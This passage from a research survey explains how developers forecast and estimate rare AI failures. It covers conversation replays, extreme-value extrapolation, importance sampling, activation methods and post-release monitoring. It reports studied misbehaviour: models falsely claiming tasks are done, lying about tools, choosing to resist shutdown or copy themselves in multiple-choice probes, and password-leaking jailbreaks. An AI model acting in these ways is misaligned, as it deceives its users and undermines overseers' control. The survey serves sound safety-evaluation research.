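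As with changed definitions, the developer can fix this by running the old version alongside the new one until it has checked the old forecasts. Without that check, outsiders cannot tell whether the method is becoming more accurate. OpenAI says it will prioritise making such comparisons possible in future cards.

### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers who cannot replay private ChatGPT conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two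 models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat forecasts and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but they can't be used to check compliance with a precise limit. Replaying WildChat conversations still reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though the conversations predate that model by more than a year.

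Replaying conversations predicted failure rates much less accurately for the six categories of behaviour connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the sample has little in common with long coding tasks.

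Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a grader needs the reasoning to see that the model was uncertain.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag anything it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this is because ordinary chats contain information about dangerous behaviour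 or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. They warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, though using a different OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the ranking.

### What a replay leaves out

The forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. For the ChatGPT study, Williams and colleagues excluded users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, along with Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through other companies' software. Someone planning a poisoning might well choose a Temporary Chat or opt out of data sharing. If so, malicious conversations would make up a smaller share of the replayed sample than of real use, and the forecast for help with violence would be too low.

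Old conversations also cannot show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. If a new model can manage a bank account, people will ask it to, but last month's chats will contain few such requests. The GPT-5 releases in the study were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

Unlike most ordinary users, attackers adapt to the model. Replayed jailbreaks were written for the old model. If the new model refuses one, the replay counts this as a success, but a real attacker would try another wording. The forecast may therefore hold for the first weeks after release and fail once a jailbreak for the new model spreads. Red teams are better suited to finding such weaknesses because they can respond to what the model writes, but their success rate does not measure how often real users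 will exploit them.

Sample size is the main obstacle to measuring the most serious harms. OpenAI says that its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a model gives working help with a poisoning once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing a case. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below that level would take 30 million replays with no such case, more than 20 times the number of conversations in the whole study.

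## Predicting failures at larger scale from the worst test results

A test with no failures can still contain warning signs. If one input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply and another has a 1 in a trillion chance, both will probably pass a test that samples one reply to each. But the first came much closer to failing, and among millions of similar inputs, a few may come even closer. In February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic turned this idea into a forecasting method, in which they measure how close each test input comes to failure, keep the ten closest, and extrapolate from those to a much larger deployment.

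### Extreme value theory

The mathematics comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to plan for floods. A town with 100 years of river records may want a wall high enough for a flood that comes once in 10,000 years. The river's average level is little help in estimating the height of such a flood, but the highest floods on record may follow a pattern that engineers can extend to rarer floods.

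Suppose the river rises above 3 metres in one year out of ten and above 4 metres in one year out of 100. If every further metre also makes a flood ten times rarer, the river rises above 5 metres once in 1,000 years and above 6 metres once in 10,000.

Theory gives a reason to expect regular patterns like this one. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values behave in one of a few standard ways, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. If a value X is already above some high level u, the chance that it is also above x is approximately

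P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ),

as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains. Here σ sets the scale and γ the shape. When γ is positive, each further metre makes a flood rarer by a smaller factor than the last, so enormous floods are more common than the simple pattern implies. When γ is negative, floods have a maximum height. As γ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), which is the pattern in the example. The logarithm of the share of values above each level then falls in a straight line. Statisticians call this a Gumbel-type tail.

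The fit uses only the highest few observations. Using too few makes the estimate depend mostly on chance, while using too many brings in ordinary values that may not follow the pattern of the extremes.

### From ten test inputs to a forecast

Anthropic's method has six steps:

1. Draw m test inputs and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
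3. Keep the ten highest scores.
4. Estimate the share S of all inputs that score above each of them. For the i-th highest score, this is about i/(m + 1).
5. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
6. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs in deployment.

The two logarithms in the score map probabilities between 0 and 1 onto all real numbers, so a forecast from the fitted line can never be a probability above 1.

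Let Q(n) be the score that one input in n exceeds. The line gives log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(The paper's formula has log n − b in the brackets, which appears to be a sign error.) Reversing the second step turns the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 inputs, and the fitted line implies that one input in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The scores are −2.91 and −2.22, so a = −3.32 and b = −14.28. For a deployment of 100,000 inputs, log n is 11.51, and

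Q = −(11.51 − 14.28)/(−3.32) = −0.83,

which corresponds to a probability of about 10%. The formula as printed would give 99.96%.

| How rare the input is | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.83 | 10% |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | −0.14 | 32% |

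Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs halves the exponent of the worst input's failure probability, which rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² to 10⁻¹. With other data, the exponent would shrink by a different constant factor. If the developer had sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 test inputs, it would have had a 99.99% chance of seeing no failures. Yet the chance of at least one failure in a deployment of 100,000 inputs is about 36%. This is well above the worst input's 10% because many slightly less dangerous inputs add to the risk.

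Anthropic expects a straight line partly by analogy with training. A language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers train it for longer. Drawing more inputs and keeping the worst is also a kind of search, so its results might improve just as regularly. The straight line is therefore a reasonable guess, but only experiments can show whether real models follow it.

### Forecasts of dangerous answers

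Anthropic tested the method on 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a piece of harmful information, and the researchers removed any query that already contained the key word. They divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment set and compared the forecast with the actual value. Most of these experiments counted only one specific sentence of instructions as a failure, because its probability can be computed in a single pass through the model.

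For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which means assuming that −log p is log-normally distributed. The table shows each method's typical error.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

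The bell curve does badly because ordinary inputs make up nearly all of its data, and they contain little information about the extremes.

The line's worst-query forecasts missed by a factor of 47 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even a miss this large would not matter in practice. For example, a developer can safely confuse 10⁻³⁰ with 10⁻²⁶, but an equally large error between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² would not be safe.

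The typical forecast error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to a factor of about 22 with 1,000. Anthropic reports that when it used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

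Much of the error came from which queries a test set happened to include. When the researchers averaged their forecasts of behaviour frequency over many random test sets, the typical error fell from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2.4. A developer with a single small test set cannot do this. The method also gives no confidence interval, which Anthropic lists as future work, so the forecast alone cannot satisfy a specification that requires 95% confidence.

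Predicting one fixed sentence is also easier than predicting harm. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 free replies to each query and counted how many contained the key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test query. When no test query produced the key word more than half the time but some deployment query did, the forecast correctly predicted this in 75% of cases. But this version works only for fairly common failures, because 500 replies are too few to estimate a probability of one in a million.

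Angell and colleagues get around the fixed sentence by estimating the chance of any harmful reply, using reweighted samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They then compute the chance that at least one of n new queries has an elicitation probability above τ:

1 − (share of queries at or below τ)^n.

The predictions were accurate for reworded versions of 309 harmful requests, but they were for a set only about 2.3 times as large as the measured one. If an analyst estimates the share by counting test queries, the formula gives zero for any level that no test query reached. Predicting beyond the highest level reached requires an assumption about the tail, such as Anthropic's assumption that it follows a straight line.

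### Forecasts of misaligned choices

Developers who build products on a language model give it standing instructions, such as to act as a patient medical assistant. Some instructions might make the model more likely to choose harmful actions. To study this, Anthropic generated about 100,000 sets of instructions and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 questions, each with two possible answers. One asked whether it would resist a temporary shutdown, and others asked whether it would accept more power or a chance to copy itself elsewhere.

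Here the elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the misaligned answer under a given set of instructions. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve forecast. But in many of these cases, some instructions in the test set had already made the misaligned answer the more likely one, so there was little left to predict. When none had, the advantage was much smaller, with average errors of 0.14 and 0.18.

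The line was far more accurate than the bell curve at predicting how many sets of instructions would make the misaligned answer more likely than not. Its typical error was a factor of 11, compared with a factor of about 12,500 for the bell curve. Anthropic acknowledges that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

The researchers also tried using the forecasts to save money on red-teaming. A red team with a fixed budget can buy many attack prompts from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. Using the forecasts led to the right choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that succeeded more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

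### What the forecasts assume

All of these experiments drew the test and deployment inputs from the same distribution. One model wrote all the queries about a given substance from the same instruction, and the researchers split them at random. In real deployments, traffic changes and attackers try something else after a refusal, but Anthropic did not test either situation.

The deployment sets were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require billions of queries. Anthropic thinks that going further would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. That may be too optimistic, since a small error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended. Suppose the worst of 1,000 test inputs has an elicitation probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the exponent shrinks with every tenfold increase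 in inputs, by 20% in one fit and 10% in another. For 100,000 inputs, the forecasts are about 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁶. For a billion inputs, they are about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹¹, so the gap grows from a factor of about 2,500 to about 250,000.

### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, break the error of Anthropic's forecast into parts:

forecast − true highest score = luck + curvature − missed group,

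plus a remainder that is small for many kinds of tail.

Luck makes the forecast too high on average, and its effect differs between models only in size. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,001 value, but the score's true rarity varies from test to test and averages about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The method also underestimates the rarity of the next few scores, though by less, so the fitted line overstates how quickly scores rise as inputs become rarer. If the tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast equals the worst score expected in a deployment 460 times as large as the test. This probably helps explain why only 34% of Anthropic's worst-query forecasts were too low.

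Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias, but the random variation remains. In one of their settings, with 44 test inputs and 891 deployment inputs, the corrections would cut the mean squared error due to luck by about 30%. No forecast of this kind based on the same ten scores could cut that error by much more than half.

The forecast is wrong when the true tail bends away from the line. It is too high if scores level off among the rarest inputs, and too low if they rise faster and faster.

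The third part is the most dangerous. If one input in 10,000 uses an unusual code that gets past a model's refusals 90% of the time, a test of 1,000 inputs will probably contain none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The fitted line then describes only the other inputs, and might put the worst-case failure probability at one in a billion when it is actually 90%.

Even with a better curve, scores on common inputs cannot reliably predict a model's scores on a rare group if they contain little information about that group. By the rule of three, a test needs about 30 million inputs to have a 95% chance of including a member of a one-in-ten-million group, which is as many as it takes to check the failure rate by counting. Extrapolation requires fewer test inputs than counting only when the worst inputs in deployment are more extreme versions of inputs in the test.

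Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked because the error was large, the forecast from 250 messages was about 0.05%, but the highest probability among 2,050 others was 3.2%.

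Anthropic's queries all came from one source, and real users' messages are probably more varied, which may be why the errors went in opposite directions. A developer therefore cannot rely on the method's usual overestimates as a safety margin.

Changes in traffic are another source of error in these predictions. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two input distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

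### Training models to have predictable tails

If the shape of a model's tail makes forecasts fail, a developer could try to change the model. Schwarzer and Niekum do this by training the model to reduce the forecast error. At each step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the highest test scores, compare it with the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the squared difference. The split changes at every step, so the model cannot simply adapt to one test set.

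This signal alone can make a model more dangerous, because raising the test scores is one way to correct a forecast that is too low. In a trial without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest chance of leaking a secret rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk, and penalises changes to the model's usual behaviour.

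The first of two main experiments was a password game. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, received a secret word and an instruction never to reveal it, and each input tried to extract the word. Most of the inputs were moderately effective jailbreaks. About one in 300 came from a computer search for the most effective wording, so 87% of test sets would contain none of these, while nearly every deployment set would contain at least one. The researchers trained the model on 33 passwords and tested it on seven new ones. This training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly against leaking the password and correcting the forecasts afterwards without changing the model each reduced the error by a factor of less than 6.

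In the second experiment, an agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal. Most grids had no traps, but about one in 650 had many. The new training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for higher reward. It did better only when the researchers also used the training grids to correct the forecasts afterwards. With that correction, the factors were 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training.

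In the password game, the main method lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as training directly against leaks did. A developer who has already tested a model in other ways may not want to change it that much, so Schwarzer and Niekum also tried a gentler version that keeps risk scores closer to their original values. This version reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat messages, where forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of messages.

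### Predictable failures can still be dangerous

A forecast can be accurate even when the model is unsafe. For example, a model that always reveals its password has a perfectly predictable worst case. A developer therefore needs a forecast that is both accurate and low. If an accurate forecast puts the worst input's failure probability at 30%, the developer has a good reason not to release the model.

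Training can also make a score less meaningful. In the password game, the score covers only the first piece of text in the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, it leaked the password in 388 of them, and afterwards in none. A developer would need a similar check for every score used in training, preferably with a measure that training never used.

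The method also requires deployment-sized sets of inputs during training, which forecasting is supposed to replace. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful to a developer who needs many forecasts from small tests. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots, and tested them only on new examples of the kinds of input used in training. A kind of jailbreak that nobody included could still succeed far more often than the line predicts.

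## Estimating probabilities too small to sample directly

The forecasts in the previous section start from the elicitation probability of each test input, which is hard to measure by direct sampling when it is tiny. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that estimating a one-in-a-billion probability by counting failures, with a standard error of 10% of that probability, takes about 100 billion samples. Testers can avoid much of that sampling by drawing from a distribution where failures are more common and correcting for the difference, by reaching a rare failure through a series of likelier steps, or by estimating the probability from the model's internal activations.

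### Importance sampling

Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's data in one run out of a million. In one run in ten million it misreads a folder name, and in nine in ten million it runs a faulty clean-up script. A tester makes an altered version of the agent, which statisticians call a proposal, that fails far more often. The tester then weights each failure by its true probability divided by its probability under the proposal:

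probability of failure = E_q[(p(y) / q(y)) × B(y)].

Here p(y) is the chance that the original agent produces run y, q(y) is the chance that the altered one does, and B(y) is 1 if the run is a failure and 0 if not. The average is over runs of the altered agent.

If the altered agent misreads the folder in 5% of runs and runs the faulty script in 45%, both failures are 500,000 times as common as before, so each gets a weight of 1/500,000. A thousand runs with 500 failures give

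500 × (1/500,000) / 1,000 = 1 in a million,

with a standard error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need a billion runs to be as precise.

The estimate is right on average if the altered agent can produce every failure that the original can. It is precise only if the alteration makes all the important failures more common by similar factors. The same formula works for random inputs, with p and q as the probabilities of a message under two mixes of messages.

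### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs a score s that rises as a sample gets closer to failure. The tester sets a series of levels L₁, L₂, and so on up to L_K, where failure begins, and multiplies the chances of passing from each level to the next:

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Suppose the tester draws 1,000 samples and sets the first level so that 100 of them pass. The tester discards the other 900, copies the remaining 100 until there are 1,000 again, and makes random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes a copy back below the level. About a tenth of the new samples will pass the next level. If failure begins at the sixth level, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, although each step had a probability of about one in ten.

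Many harms have no obvious score. An agent either deletes the data or doesn't, and it isn't clear which of two harmless runs came closer to deleting it.

### Extrapolation from activations

Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the activations or logits that a language model produces on ordinary inputs, then calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would cause a failure, even if no sample landed there. Activations are the lists of numbers the model computes from its input. Logits are the scores it computes from the last activations, one for each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

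Wu and Hilton do this by splitting each activation into a part a, which lies along one direction that matters for the output, and a remainder b. They treat the two parts as independent, so n samples can be recombined into n² artificial ones:

estimate = (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ causes the failure) / n².

Suppose a failure requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each of which occurs in one input in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about ten of each, and probably none with both. Pairing every a in the sample with every b gives 100 million pairs, of which about 10 × 10 = 100 are failures, or one in a million. But if an unusual a makes an unusual b ten times as likely, the true probability is one in 100,000, and the sample probably wouldn't reveal the mistake.

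### The 2024 comparison

Wu and Hilton compared these approaches on small transformers with one, two or four layers, using each approach to estimate the probability that a model would choose a particular token next. The models always chose the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness came from the inputs. These were random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal digits, or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters.

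To find the true probabilities, they took eight kinds of input and ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind through each model. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per kind with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could make only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, so plain sampling would usually produce no instances of a target token.

One importance sampler raised the probability of each input token separately, according to how strongly it pushed the model towards the target. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could also discover combinations that worked together. Wu and Hilton adapted it from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. They scored every estimate q against the true probability p with

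p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The average scores were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the logits | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens treated separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
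| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every size. However, a score of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or 11 times too high, so these methods could not check a precise limit. Giving the recombination method many more samples helped only up to a point, and it still performed worse than the importance samplers, so its main problem was the assumption of independence.

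Wu and Hilton point out that a formal event can be more complicated than the output of one particular token, which a developer could simply block. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains a bug.

### Why the losing approach still appealed

An importance sampler has to find inputs that make the model fail, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so the sampler would estimate that output's probability as zero. But treating the output as random immediately gives an estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 presents a similar difficulty, because its trigger is also too hard to find.

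The methods also differ in how developers could use their estimates. To lower an importance-sampling estimate, developers would find failing inputs and train the model on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. An activation estimate could in principle guide training without any failing inputs. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges that more advanced samplers might have outperformed the two it tested. ARC did not build them because it was more interested in activation methods.

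### The best method depends on the cost of errors

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark with a new score and a new method. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite when an estimate is zero, which importance samplers often return for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton got round this by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, but nobody would know those in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead use

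∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q,

where p is again the true probability and q the estimate. The small constant ε keeps the result finite, and α controls how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high. At α = 2 it costs nearly five times as much.

The new method applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of text. The score is the gap between the target token's logit and the highest other logit, and the random changes follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. With α = 1.5, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. With α = 2, recombined activations beat splitting, because that method tends to overestimate.

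A regulator checking a limit on catastrophes might well prefer a method that overestimates their probability. But the overestimates were largest for the rarest events, so the regulator could block a system that easily meets the limit. The splitting method's weakness is that it may reach activations that don't correspond to any text a user could type.

The benchmark's reference probabilities are also uncertain because they are estimated by sampling. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of about 48%.

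### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model's replies to one fixed prompt are harmful. To build a proposal distribution, they average the model's activations separately over safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference to its activations as it generates a reply, which makes harmful replies more common. They can also mix in the original model's probabilities, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, to keep the importance weights from varying too much.

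The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for made-up facts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). However, the comparison left out prompts with no harmful reply among the 10,000 samples, so the method's smallest estimates, which go down to five in a trillion, have no independent check.

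In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used techniques from statistical physics to estimate how often an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories would continue a story about a rhinoceros in very hard-to-read prose. Their program cut a continuation at a random point, had the model regenerate the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favoured difficult text. They repeated this with increasingly strong preferences for difficult text, then reweighted the results to recover the original probabilities.

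With about 400 million generated tokens, Dorman and colleagues could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could with the same number. Doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates for the rarest text by nearly 100%, so they trust those estimates only to the right order of magnitude. Much of the "difficult" text was one syllable repeated dozens of times. Their method needs only the model's completions, so outsiders could use it without access to the weights.

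Yang and colleagues instead change the model's weights. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to make a rare event common, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. Training is guided by a separate score that can be useful before the event has occurred. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the score could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command.

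The tests covered 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most of the events were a given token appearing somewhere in a reply of 10 to 50 tokens. Estimates for these events were easy to check because a model computes the probability of every token at each step, so testers can add up the target token's chances without waiting for it to appear, which they can't do for harmful advice.

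For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token replies, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. With training included, the saving in computation was still about 950-fold. For the rarest of the events that required three words to appear in any order, the saving was only about 11-fold. For common events, training used far more computation than it saved.

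Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the AI company Goodfire, claim a 30-fold saving with a method that extrapolates between two models. They took Qwen 3 4B and a version with its tendency to refuse removed, and blended their logits:

logits(α) = α × original + (1 − α) × unsafe version.

They measured how often the blend complied with a harmful request at values of α where it complied fairly often. The logarithm of that rate fell roughly in a straight line as α increased, and they extended the line to α = 1, the original model. If the blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% of the time at α = 0.7, the forecast rate for the original model is one in 100,000.

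The 30-fold figure applies to sorting prompts, not to estimating rates accurately. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts with which the model never complied in 100 rollouts (complete sampled replies) and tried to predict which would succeed at least once in 100,000. Their method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts, but it would sort the prompts equally well if every estimated rate were 100 times too low. The method also beat importance sampling, but only a simple version that used the unsafe model directly, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues recommend.

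| Work | What varies | Event | Rarest probability checked against ordinary sampling or a separate calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | One chosen token | 1 in a billion |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | One chosen token | 1 in a billion |
| Angell and colleagues | Replies | Harmful, sycophantic or made-up answers | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Dorman and colleagues | Replies | Unusually hard, easy, likely or unlikely text | About 1 in a million |
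| Yang and colleagues | Replies | Chosen tokens or profanity | 1 in a billion |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Replies | Compliance with a harmful request | About 1 in 100,000 |

The rarest verified events are therefore the least like real harm. A chatbot's failure rate also depends on both kinds of randomness. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with a method like Wu and Hilton's.

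None of these experiments tested an agent that uses tools. Yang and colleagues say agents motivated their work, and Angell and colleagues offer a formula for longer conversations that multiplies the weights from every turn, but they haven't tested it. Pernice and Aranguri argue that their method would work with any pass-or-fail test, but they tried it only on single replies.

Importance sampling is difficult on long tasks because small differences in token probabilities multiply. If an altered agent makes each of a run's 1,000 tokens 1% more probable than the original agent does, the run's weight is 1/1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 21,000. Slightly different runs can then have very different weights, and a few of them may dominate the estimate.

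### Failures the sampler never reaches

In the example of the agent that deletes data, suppose the tester's alteration makes only one of the two failures more common. The altered agent misreads the folder name in half of its runs, but it runs the faulty script only once in 100 million, less often than the original. A thousand runs would contain about 500 misread folders and almost certainly no faulty script. The estimate would be one in ten million, a tenth of the true probability, and its standard error would still appear to be 3%. A developer with a limit of one in five million would pass the test even though the true probability is five times that limit.

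The formula is still right on average, but only because about one in 100,000 such tests would include the faulty script, whose weight of 90 would raise the estimate to about 9%.

Testers often check an importance sampler by measuring how much its weights vary. In this example every observed failure has the same weight, so the sampler would pass perfectly. Yang and colleagues warn that this check cannot detect failures nobody has observed, and that their penalty for drifting from the original cannot recover a kind of failure that the training score ignores. They recommend a training score that is too broad rather than too narrow, because including harmless attempts to delete data wastes samples, while leaving out a real route to failure makes the estimate too low.

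The other methods can go wrong in a similar way. In multilevel splitting, copies of samples close to one kind of failure can crowd out samples that lead to another. The blended models would give a misleading trend if a failure came from a hidden trigger rather than a weakened tendency to refuse. Using several proposals built in different ways might reveal a kind of failure that one proposal misses, unless they all miss it. In the example, ten million ordinary runs would reveal the problem by producing about ten failures instead of the one predicted, but importance sampling was supposed to avoid those runs.

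### ARC's attempt to beat sampling

ARC wants to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights and structure, at least as accurately as sampling could with the same amount of computation. For example, if a unit adds up 100 independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 100. The chance that the sum exceeds 50 can then be calculated without running the network, and is about one in 3.5 million.

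In 2026, ARC researchers extended this kind of calculation to networks with many layers. They track the mean, the variance and some finer details of the activations from one layer to the next. Parulekar and Liu note that the method can outperform sampling, including for rare events, but that the results cover wide, simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Language models have trained weights and take text as input. ARC has since opened a public competition to improve such estimates for small random networks.

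David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who doubted the wide-distribution proposal, thinks the full programme has a close to zero chance of success. One of his objections is that some of what a model learns has no deeper explanation. A model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is what people write, and no analysis of its structure could derive this from anything simpler. An explanation of an agent that searches the web would also have to include facts about what is on the web.

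ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples, on the grounds that nothing has shaped the world's data to fool evaluators. That argument weakens as more of a model's inputs come from other AI models, which have also been trained.

ARC's researchers acknowledge the obstacles. Jacob Hilton calls the programme daunting and ambitious, but Paul Christiano still expects the problems to be solved. According to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually gave the ambitious version a 10% to 20% chance of success.

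## Checking the bound after release

After release, a developer can measure failures in real use instead of predicting them. It grades a random sample of each day's conversations, keeps a running estimate of the failure rate, and acts when the estimate crosses a preset threshold. The specification should name the action, such as withdrawing an update or switching off a feature, because a developer that chooses its response after the threshold is crossed may choose a mild one.

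Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a day and the developer grades 100,000 of them. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, the sample contains one bad conversation on an average day. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would add about ten false flags, so a person has to read each flagged conversation before counting it as a failure, which takes about ten minutes a day.

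### Looking every day without constant false alarms

The daily count of bad conversations varies by chance. When the average is one, about 2% of days have four or more, so a developer that raised the alarm at four would get about seven false alarms a year. An ordinary 95% test also accumulates false alarms when repeated, because its error rate applies to a single look planned in advance. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) calls an alarm "anytime-valid" if its false-alarm guarantee holds however often the operator looks.

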